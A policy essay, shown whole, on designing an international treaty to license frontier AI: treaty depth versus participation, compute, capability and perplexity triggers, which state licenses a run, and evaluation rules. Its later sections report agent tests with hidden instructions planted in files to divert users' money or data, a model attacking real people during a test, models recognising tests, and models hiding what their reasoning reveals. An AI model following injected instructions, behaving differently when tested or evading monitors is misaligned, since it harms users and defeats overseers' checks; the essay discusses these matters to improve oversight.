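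The weak point is the rule that every invited state must accept. In the same example, the fifth state would be better off outside the treaty, where it would benefit from the others' cuts without making any. It joins only because its refusal would stop the whole agreement, and Gilligan acknowledges that real treaties seldom work like this. According to the economist Scott Barrett, whose conditions are summarised in VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, an environmental agreement is stable only if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. A member can want to leave even when every member is better off than it would be with no treaty.

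### What 211 environmental treaties show

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues tested the trade-off on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013). They recorded each one's features and how many states had ratified it by 2006, allowing for its age and subject.

| Feature of the treaty | Estimated effect on ratifications |
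|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | No significant effect |
| Enforcement | No significant effect |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer |
| Procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Assistance for all members | 79% more |
| Assistance for developing countries | 648% more |

Precise duties therefore seem to put states off, while assistance attracts them. The result for monitoring and enforcement is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because Bernauer and colleagues coded each feature only as present or absent, and they accept that many of the enforcement clauses may have had little force. Negotiators might also have dropped the most demanding proposals before the treaties reached ratification. The last figure in the table almost certainly exaggerates the effect of assistance, because treaties that need many poor countries as members are the most likely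 to offer it.

These also measure depth by what members promise in writing. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, instead defines depth as how much members actually trade with one another, which can differ greatly from what they promised.

A more basic difficulty for AI is that the study counts every ratification equally. An AI treaty could lose 30% of its potential members and hardly suffer if none of them had a frontier developer. It could also have 190 members and achieve little without the United States.

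### A worked example with three groups of states

Suppose State A hosts 70% of the computing power used for frontier AI and would accept licensing criteria up to a strictness of 6 out of 10. State B hosts 20% and would accept up to 4. All other states together host 10% and would accept up to 2. States outside the treaty have no rules.

These numbers are invented, but the real distribution is also very uneven. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists by name the frontier safety policies of four companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. All four are American or American-owned.

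There are two simple ways to calculate how much protection a treaty gives. One is to multiply each member's share by the strictness of its rules and add up the results. The other is to look only at the least regulated developer anywhere.

| Treaty | Who joins | Share times strictness | Least regulated developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at level 6 | A | 70 × 6 = 420 | 0 |
| Everyone at level 4 | A and B | 90 × 4 = 360 | 0 |
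| Everyone at level 2 | All states | 100 × 2 = 200 | 2 |
| Tiered: 6, 4 and 2 | All states | 420 + 80 + 20 = 520 | 2 |

The first method ranks the tiered treaty best and a low common level worst. Under the second, the strict uniform treaties are worthless, and only the level that every state accepts gives any protection. The second method also rates the tiered treaty no better than the uniform treaty at level 2, because its bottom tier is just as lax.

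The first row is not really a treaty, since A is alone in it and could pass the same rules as national law. Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. If A would have regulated at level 6 anyway, and the others not at all, the tiered treaty adds only 100 of its 520 points. If A would otherwise have stopped at level 3, the treaty adds 310.

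The uniform rows also assume that no state goes beyond the common level. Under minimum criteria, A could stay at 6 in a treaty that required only 4, raising the total for A and B from 360 to 500. But A might not stay at 6 if its developers complained that B's faced looser rules.

Rivalry could damage the tiered treaty for the same reason. If A refuses to accept any rule stricter than B's, the levels become 4, 4 and 2, and the total drops from 520 to 380. The states in Gilligan's model care about how much pollution they suffer and do not mind if a neighbour gets a better deal, but the United States and China probably would mind.

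### Which AI risks fit which case

Adding up the shares makes most sense for harms that grow with the amount of AI activity, such as minor accidents or fraud using popular models. If 70% of the activity follows strict rules, harm should be much lower, although some criminals will switch to less regulated models.

The least regulated developer matters most when a single failure is enough to cause serious harm. If a company releases the weights of a model that can help build a biological weapon, other countries cannot get the weights back, however careful their own licensing is. Theft is similar when several developers have models of roughly equal ability, because a thief can target the developer with the worst security. But if one developer's models are far ahead of the rest, that developer's security matters most.

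Loss of control over a model during training falls somewhere in between. Strict rules in A lower the overall chance of a disaster, because most training happens there, but they cannot bring it below the chance of a disaster in the laxest state.

Only developers that can build a dangerous model count for this purpose. If A and B are the only states with enough computing power to build one, a treaty between them at level 4 gives a protection of 4, not 0, and no other state needs to join yet. How long this lasts is uncertain. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a given model. The proposals they reviewed set thresholds for regulation from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations used in training), a ten-thousandfold range. A treaty with a threshold at the lower end would need many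 more countries to join.

### A small, strict club that grows

In this design, a few states agree on demanding criteria and admit others that accept them. They can negotiate faster than 190 governments, and reluctant states cannot weaken the text while it is being drafted. Research on trade agreements gives some support for starting small. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that the trade-off between breadth and depth applies to a group's first agreement, because larger groups have more varied preferences. They expect it to be absent in follow-up agreements.

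A club of the most willing states would be a poor choice for AI, however. In the example, a tiered treaty without A scores only 100 points. The governments that signed the September 2026 call for common rules could form a club quite easily, but it would leave out both countries that dominate frontier AI. It might still be useful if its members refused to buy unlicensed models. A club of the United States, China and a few others would cover far more of the risk but would be much harder to form.

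Later members would also have to accept rules they had no part in writing. The World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, wants a framework centred on the United Nations, with all countries represented. Its report had co-leaders from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge. A club could answer part of this objection by publishing its entry conditions and giving new members an equal vote. But less ambitious members could then vote to weaken the criteria, as in the eleven-state example, so the club would need a rule making standards harder to lower than to raise.

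### A framework convention with later protocols

A framework convention sets out general aims, creates institutions, and leaves precise duties to later agreements called protocols. States can join the convention without joining every protocol. The Council of Europe adopted a framework convention on AI in 2024 that deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The climate treaties are a discouraging precedent. In Bernauer and colleagues' data, 170 states had ratified the UN climate convention, which set no numerical targets, but only 109 had ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which did, though the protocol had been open for five fewer years. The ozone treaties did better. The original ozone convention set no reduction targets, but the Montreal Protocol did, and it had 164 ratifications by 2006. The protocol also created a fund to help developing countries.

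It is unclear how deep the Montreal Protocol was. Downs and colleagues point out that most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before states had ratified it, and they cite economists who thought producers would have made similar cuts voluntarily.

AI researchers have proposed this design too. Scholefield and colleagues describe a *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Cass-Beggs and others, which is stricter than its name suggests. An international laboratory would develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop models above an "unacceptable" level until there were adequate safeguards. The World Internet Conference also favours broad consensus, because AI's risks cross borders and no country can contain them alone. This is a good argument for wide membership, but the conference's report also lists large differences in countries' capacity and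 priorities as an obstacle to consensus, and these differences would tend to lower the common standard.

The main drawback is delay, because states may take credit for joining the convention but never agree on a demanding protocol. An expiry date on the first protocol would partly remedy this, since governments would have to negotiate again. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* presents an economic model in which broad, shallow and short-lived agreements leave countries better off than narrow, deep and lasting ones. However, the model deals with problems such as climate change, where every contribution adds to a common stock, so it is less relevant to a danger that one careless developer could cause.

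### Duties that rise with hosting capacity

A tiered treaty would place the heaviest duties on states that host the most frontier computing power. This follows Gilligan's reasoning and resembles the Kyoto Protocol, which set different emission limits for different countries. Countries with no frontier developers would not have to build an inspectorate.

Thompson and Verdier argue in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that offering every state the same deal is wasteful, because some need less persuasion than others, but that negotiating separately with each takes much more work. Two or three tiers of terms, with a clear dividing line between them, would be a reasonable compromise.

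The greater danger is that developers move to states in the bottom tier to avoid stricter rules. Drafters could prevent this by having those states agree to license no frontier training until they adopt the top tier's criteria and can enforce them. This would give them less work without weakening the standard. If the "other states" in the example accepted this, the least regulated developer would be in B, at level 4 instead of level 2. These states would be giving up a possible AI industry, at least for a while, and would probably want something in return, such as access to models or help setting up a regulator.

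This would not solve the problem of rivalry between A and B. Two states that both host leading developers should probably be in the same tier, even if one has several times as much computing power as the other.

### A strict core with optional annexes

The last design gives every member the same short list of strict duties and makes further annexes optional. MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, works roughly this way. Its parties must accept the annexes on oil and noxious liquids but can decline others, such as the one on sewage.

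The core of an AI treaty should consist of duties where one lax state can endanger everyone, such as securing model weights. Annexes could cover subjects where each additional member helps a little and a missing one does little harm. Governments that disagree about many aspects of AI could then still join, and an annex that worked well could move into the core later.

Scholefield and colleagues propose something close to a strict core without the annexes. Developers above a computing threshold would face audits of their models, information security and governance, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This treaty would be very deep by Downs and colleagues' definition, because no government currently lets a foreign body stop its companies' training runs. The United States would be particularly unlikely to accept the network's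 power to pause development.

A treaty with a common core still involves a trade-off between strictness and participation, because negotiators must decide how strict the core is. They will also be tempted to move every difficult subject into an optional annex, which would leave the core as little more than a duty to license. The best safeguard is to agree on the core's purpose before negotiating its contents.

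### When the treaty should take effect

Whichever design they choose, drafters must set the number of ratifications needed to bring the treaty into force. Counting states makes little sense when so few of them host frontier developers. The Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, but according to Gilligan they accounted for 82% of the world's consumption of the chemicals it regulated.

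An AI treaty could take effect only once states with a set share of frontier computing power had ratified it. In the example, a threshold of 85% would require both A and B to ratify. Because the treaty would not start without both, neither would have to restrain its developers while the other's carried on freely, and neither could benefit from the other's restraint by staying out. This comes close to the unanimity in Gilligan's model, at least for the two states that matter most.

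The drawback, as with a computing-power rule for amendments, is a veto that A or B might use to demand weaker criteria or to delay. Drafters could reduce this problem by letting some duties start earlier among the states that had already ratified. Reporting serious incidents to one another would be a good duty to start early, because it places little burden on developers and is useful even when some countries do not take part.

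## Defining who needs a licence and which state issues it

A treaty that leaves every licensing condition to national governments may still need common rules on who needs a licence and which state issues it. Suppose a company has its head office in one country, rents a data centre in a second and sells access to its model in a third. The company would need three licences if all three governments claimed the right to license the model, but none if each government assumed the job belonged to another or set its threshold just above this model.

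Common rules on who needs a licence and which state issues it would leave states more discretion than common licensing criteria would, because each licensing state could still decide what to require of applicants.

### Four possible triggers

The test that decides who needs a licence is the scope trigger. The four main candidates differ in how easily a developer could get around them and how soon they go out of date:

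| Trigger | How a regulator measures it | How a developer could evade it | How fast it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Data-centre records, or an estimate from the size of the model and its training data | Split a run between companies, or leave some stages out of the count | Within a year or two |
| Measured capability | Tests on the trained model | Test it half-heartedly, or train it to hide an ability | Each test lasts until most models get nearly full marks |
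| Developer's revenue or spending | Accounts and invoices | Put the project in a new company with no revenue | Slowly for revenue, faster for spending, because computing gets cheaper |
| A list drawn up by a body | The body's own judgement, using data from developers | Develop in secret, or lobby to stay off the list | As soon as the body falls behind new models |

Most proposals use training compute, mainly because a developer can estimate it before training starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) points out that regulating capabilities would be more direct, but governments often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained, when thieves may already be able to steal it. For a standard language model, the usual estimate of compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), is six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in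 the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A fixed compute threshold can become too high or too low over time. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But developers also keep using more compute, so the threshold covers more and more ordinary models, which is a reason to raise it. Belfield puts the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and thought a training run 10,000 times larger might be possible by 2030.

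Whether the licensing threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the treaty is for. If it is meant to cover only the most capable models of the day, the threshold should rise as models improve. But a model that can help build a biological weapon is no safer once a better model exists, so a treaty that kept raising its threshold would need another way to cover older dangerous capabilities as they became cheap to reproduce.

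Either way, the parties have to revise the threshold often. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed one proposal for the parties to meet at least once a year to reconsider it, and another for a review every couple of months. Tacit acceptance, as used in shipping treaties, would be far too slow, so the parties would have to let a technical body change the threshold within agreed limits.

A capability trigger is a more direct measure of danger. According to Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. That would be a problem if passing led to a ban, but it matters less if the developer only has to apply for a licence. However, tests become less useful as models improve. Understanding AI describes how scores on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, rose from 43.9%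 for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so there was little left to measure, and companies stopped reporting their scores.

A developer's revenue is easy to check but has little to do with how dangerous its models are. A start-up could spend billions of its investors' dollars on a model before it earned anything, and a government laboratory might have no revenue at all. A treaty would also leave out state-run projects if it copied New York's law, which applies to a "person". IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* quotes the definition as covering individuals, companies and other nongovernmental groups.

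A list can include a model that every numerical test misses. Bank regulators already use such a list. Each year the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, uses a formula and some judgement to name the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. Listing AI models would be harder because a developer can keep a new model secret, whereas these banks are large and publish accounts. Governments would also press the body that keeps the list to leave their own companies off.

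### One model under three laws

The European Union, California and New York have all set thresholds for frontier models. Here they are applied to an invented model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, whose developer has revenue of $400 million a year:

| Jurisdiction | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Is the invented model covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, whatever the developer's revenue | Duties apply since August 2025 | Yes, once the developer offers it on the EU market |
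| California | More than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 | No |
| New York | More than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above its compute threshold poses "systemic risk". The provider must evaluate and secure the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but it can contest the presumption. The European Commission can also designate models below that level, so the EU combines a compute threshold with a list of designated models.

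The American laws require less. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), every developer of a frontier model in New York must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, and those above the revenue limit must also register and publish a safety framework. Under the section of the law in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), large developers may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a licence but is closer to registration, because the duty is to file information.

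Small changes to the example alter the result. Suppose the developer adds 8 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good answers. California counts these operations too, so the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ makes the model a frontier model, but the extra duties still don't apply to the developer. If a company with revenue of $200 million then buys the developer, their combined revenue passes $500 million and the extra duties apply from the following year. Both states count the revenue of affiliates, which Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* defines as companies under common control.

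The treaty proposals are much stricter. Scholefield and colleagues report that one of them, by Tolga Bilge, would prohibit all models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The original invented model would therefore be banned under that treaty, regulated in Europe and outside the frontier rules in California. Yet it took only 1.5 times as much compute as GPT-4, a model from 2023, so it is probably far from the frontier in 2026.

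National definitions also keep changing. According to Mondaq, New York originally defined a large developer as one that had spent $100 million on computing for frontier models, but lawmakers agreed to use revenue instead to match California. The New York State Senate's amending bill repealed and replaced the whole 2025 text before it had taken effect. By November 2026 there was already a proposal for a second law, which could require independent audits and limit developers' computing resources (StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026)). Illinois has its own law, which starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). If a treaty didn't set a common trigger, its parties' definitions would probably diverge in the same way.

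### Why the same compute can produce very different models

Reinforcement learning is the main reason. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first stage of training. GPT-4o scored 127 for overall capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The change came at roughly the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

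Researchers disagree about whether a compute threshold should count only pretraining or later stages too. A treaty should count every stage, because developers could otherwise move work into an uncounted one. But even a full count weights all operations equally, although some methods improve a model's abilities far more per operation than others.

Distillation creates a different gap, because a small model trained on a large one's answers picks up much of its ability with a fraction of the compute. New York's original definition included distilled models if the computing cost more than $5 million, the National Law Review noted. The definition that takes effect in January refers to training operations. A treaty could require a licence for any model distilled from a licensed one if the distillation costs more than a modest sum, although a regulator may struggle to prove that a developer copied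 a competitor's model through its public service.

The training total also leaves out the computation used to run the model. A reasoning model often does better with more time or more attempts, so a customer with a large computing budget can get results that never appeared in the developer's own tests. The developer can't count this computation in advance because it doesn't know how much its customers will use. The licence could instead require tests with a large computing budget, and a new review if the developer later offers a much larger one.

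### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. If it gave them a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2, so lower is better. Developers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss.

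Pachocki wanted developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki expected new "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the proposal as part of a broader plan to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not name a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty.

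These limits are for companies to adopt, but a regulator could also use perplexity to decide who needs a licence. Perplexity reflects improvements in algorithms that a compute threshold would miss. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good predictor with a tenth of the compute, its perplexity stays the same. For this reason, a member of the evaluation group METR called the measure "directionally much better than just compute", in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

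Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own figures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) summarises them:

- **It misses reinforcement learning.** GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but a capability score of 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.
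- **It is easy to game.** A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse without making the model weaker, at almost no cost.
- **It could push developers the wrong way.** If only pretraining had a limit, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce behaviour that people did not intend.

A perplexity trigger doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which is a serious omission. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, so the trigger would have missed most of the progress in between. Pretraining has improved quickly again since then, which makes perplexity more informative for the newest models.

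Comparing different companies' models is also difficult, because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 1/16. If the first model's developer splits the word into two tokens, each gets a probability of 1/4 on average, and the perplexity is 4. If the other developer splits it into four, each gets 1/2, and the perplexity is 2, even though the models predict the word equally well. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any fixed limit. A regulator could fix this by scoring every model per character on the same secret text.

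That would not stop deliberate gaming. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than none and could form part of a wider set of measures. Kaplan likewise wants to track loss alongside a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

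### A trigger in two stages

Compute is the only measure a regulator can estimate reasonably firmly before training starts, so licensing of development has to begin with it. A treaty could require a licence for any run above a common compute threshold, counting pretraining, reinforcement learning and other later training. If a model below the threshold showed a dangerous ability on a standard test, the treaty could require its developer to stop further training and deployment and apply for a licence. This second rule would cover many distilled models and more efficient ones, but only after they existed.

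A technical body could also add models to a list, giving its reasons. Developers could report their models' perplexity to this body to help it notice early if the compute threshold had become too high. Developers' revenue would be a better basis for setting fees than for granting exemptions.

### Four grounds for jurisdiction

Belfield considers two groups of models that a government might want to oversee: those trained on its territory and those trained by companies headquartered there. A treaty could also give authority to the state where the chips are or the state where people use the model.

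Under a **place of training** rule, the state where the training run takes place licenses the developer. Its inspectors can visit the data centre and its courts can order the run to stop. But a developer can choose where to train, and it may split one run between countries.

Under a rule based on the developer's legal seat, the company's home state issues the licence, and its regulator can question the people who make the decisions. The company also needs only one licence, however many data centres it uses. But a company may be able to move its legal seat by filing papers.

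Under a **location of chips** rule, each state licenses the operators of large data centres on its territory, whoever their customers are. The operators must then check what customers are running, although they know much less about a model than its developer does. The rule also covers heavy computation when a model is used, which the other rules can miss. Belfield describes a check in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.

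The **place of deployment** is the main ground for jurisdiction in the EU's AI Act, which applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. New York's disclosure rule combines several grounds, since it covers development, deployment or operation "in whole or in part" in the state. A deployment rule protects a country's own users but, like a ban on sales, does not cover training. It also does not cover a model that a developer keeps for its own use.

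### What ships and banks suggest about the seat

In shipping, the connection to a state can be only a matter of paperwork. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define the term. In 1986 governments agreed on a separate convention that would have tied registration to the nationality of owners or crews and to management in the flag state, but it has never entered into force.

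Other states can do little to enforce the undefined requirement of a genuine link between a ship and its flag state. Guinea seized the tanker *Saiga* in 1997 and later argued that it did not have to recognise the ship's nationality, because the ship had no genuine link with Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected this argument in 1999, holding that the requirement exists to make flag states carry out their duties and does not let other states challenge a registration. An AI treaty that relied on a developer's registered office could therefore create flags of convenience. It should define a developer's seat by facts that inspectors can check, such as where the people who direct the training work.

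Banking offers a better way to divide the work. A bank has a home supervisor in the country of its head office and host supervisors in the other countries where it operates. The collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) in 1991 showed the danger of having no effective home supervisor. BCCI's holding company was in Luxembourg, its main banks were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and it ran much of its business from London. No regulator oversaw the whole group, which had hidden enormous losses and fraud.

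In 1992 the Basel Committee responded with minimum standards. A capable home authority must supervise an international bank as a whole, and both the home and host authorities must consent before the bank opens an office abroad. A host authority that finds the home supervision inadequate can restrict the bank or keep it out. The EU went further in 1995 by requiring a bank to have its head office in the same country as its registered office.

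Bank licensing is only an analogy for AI licensing. A developer can rent computing power abroad much faster than a bank can build up a foreign business, which takes time and local customers. AI also has two kinds of host state, the one with the data centre and the one with the users, and they have different powers.

### A developer in A, training in B and C, with users in D

Suppose the treaty's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer with its seat in state A performs 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of a training run in state B and the same amount in state C, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶. It then sells users in state D access to the model.

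| Ground for jurisdiction | Who issues a licence | Overlap | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of training | B and C, or neither | Two licences if each counts the whole run | No licence if each counts only its own half |
| Developer's seat | A | None | A cannot inspect the data centres without help, and nobody licenses the run if A is outside the treaty |
| Location of chips | B and C, to the data-centre operators | Two sets of conditions for one run | Neither regulator supervises the developer's staff in A |
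| Place of deployment | D | One more licence for every other country with users | Nobody licenses the training |

If each state may use any ground it likes, the developer could need licences from all four. Their conditions might conflict, for example if B required the developer to give an outside evaluator a copy of the model weights while A prohibited the weights from leaving the company.

### A lead licensing state

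A treaty could avoid most of these problems by making one state responsible for each training run and giving the others narrower powers. The rules might be:

1. A developer needs one licence for each training run above the threshold. The regulator counts all the computation, in every country.
2. The lead state is the party where the people who direct the training mainly work. If that state is outside the treaty, the party that hosts the largest share of the computation takes the lead. If two parties host equal shares, they must agree which one leads before the run can start.
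3. The lead state shares the application with every party that hosts part of the run. Each host can inspect its own data centres and suspend the work there.
4. No party may let a data centre on its territory carry out part of such a run unless the lead state has licensed it.
5. A party where the developer sells access can restrict sales, but it cannot demand another licence for the training.

In the example, A issues the licence based on the full 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the developer gains nothing by splitting the run. B and C can each stop their half, and D can keep the model off its market. If A has not joined the treaty, B and C must decide which of them leads. If neither B nor C has joined, A can still license the company but would need their permission to inspect. If only D has joined, it controls only its own market.

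Much of the enforcement would depend on the fourth rule, which gives data-centre operators a simple document to ask for. A developer could still try to hide a run by dividing it among several customer accounts, so operators would have to report large or linked jobs, and regulators in different countries would have to compare the reports.

The main objection is that A may be lenient with its own company. Host states need an effective power to refuse, as bank supervisors have had since 1992, but a small country that earns a lot from its data centres may be reluctant to use it against the United States or China, the likely lead states for most runs. Whether D should rely on A's judgement about the model's safety is a separate choice that depends on how far the parties accept one another's licences.

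## Choosing which licensing criteria to fix internationally

The three main candidates for common minimum criteria are safety evaluations, security for model weights and incident reporting. Incident reporting is the closest to being ready to standardize. Governments could also agree on security levels, though these would be hard to check. Safety evaluations matter most to a licensing decision but are the least settled, so drafters need to separate the parts of testing they can fix now from those that will soon be out of date.

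### What a dangerous-capability test measures

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network or help a novice make a pathogen. Evaluators usually give the model a set of tasks and count how many it completes. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises them to define what they want to measure, then check that the tasks measure it. For example, a model could score well on a multiple-choice virology exam and still be of little help in a laboratory.

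Scores also depend on elicitation. Too little understates a model's abilities, but methods tuned too closely to one set of tasks may overstate what the model can do elsewhere.

The number of attempts alone can change the result completely. If a model has a probability *p* of completing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

probability of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

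A model that succeeds 5% of the time on one attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. A criminal trying to break into a network needs only one success, so the 92% figure may be the most realistic, but fifty attempts take fifty times as much computing as one.

Prompts are harder to standardise. The network advises evaluators to always mark different models' answers in the same way, but says they may need to prompt the models differently, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look weak. A treaty that fixed the exact wording of a test would therefore make scores easy to compare but underestimate some models.

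The guidance covers only tests that are scored automatically, often by another AI model. It leaves out several methods that a licensing authority would need, including attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people with a task, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also leaves out tests of agents (models that use tools and work through long tasks by themselves), although many of its practices apply to them. It does not cover how to interpret the results, the step where a regulator would decide whether to grant a licence.

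### The joint tests by government institutes

The network that wrote this guidance has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The members' government institutes have published three joint testing exercises, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examines who did what in each.

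In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as the group was then called. They tested one model on two software platforms to see how differences in method affected the results. The published findings are mainly about how to run such tests.

The second exercise, in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and languages. For the language part, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) examined models' safeguards in languages including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and AI models used as judges sometimes disagreed with human reviewers. A regulator that tested only in English could therefore miss a weakness that matters in other countries.

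The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. The UK led the work on cybersecurity, and Singapore led on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Singapore-led group gave two models 158 tasks, in English and eight other languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to send someone the user's money or private data. The tools were simulated, so nothing the agents did could affect real people. Human reviewers marked each attempt, and the group counted how often two AI judges disagreed with the reviewers.

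Seah and colleagues wanted to learn how to test agents, so they did not make the models' scores their main result. A regulator couldn't simply adopt their pass rate, because an agent failed a harmless task if it either followed the hidden instructions or refused to do the task. A low pass rate could therefore come from a dangerous agent or an overcautious one.

The three exercises show that institutes in different countries can share a test and learn from it, but not that they would reach the same verdict on a frontier model. The United States, which hosts most of the leading developers, took no part in the third. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, from November 2026, found no later published exercise, so the most recent joint results are more than a year old.

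### Models that recognise a test

Any test of this kind assumes that a model will behave much the same when nobody is testing it, and that assumption is getting weaker. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a model acted against real people outside its task. The institute later replayed the scenario with other models and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that newer ones attacked less but more often said they were being tested. The scores alone do not show whether the newer models behave better in general or only when they suspect a test.

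Evaluators often look for clues in a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working through a problem. But UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and that, when asked to, they have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than the institute expected. A treaty should therefore not accept clean-looking reasoning as proof that a model is safe.

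The July incident also showed that testing itself can be dangerous. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. After the incident, it paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most testing around the start of October, after restricting internet access, starting to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidering their design. A treaty that requires states to test for dangerous abilities should also require them to contain the tests, even though containment makes a test less like a real attack.

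### What to fix about testing

A treaty could fix the test, the pass mark, the procedure, or the evaluator's independence and access. The wordings below are illustrative:

| What the treaty fixes | Example of a rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Test | "Every model shall undergo the hacking tasks in Annex I." | Developers can train for known tasks, and good models soon complete nearly all of them. |
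| Pass mark | "No licence for a model that completes more than 20 of the 100 tasks." | The score depends on elicitation and partly on luck. |
| Procedure | "The regulator shall decide on a licence only after considering tests for hacking and biological weapons." | A lenient regulator can consider bad results and grant the licence anyway. |
| Independence and access | "The regulator shall choose the evaluator, and the developer shall supply the model without its safeguards." | Few organisations are qualified, and developers fear leaks. |

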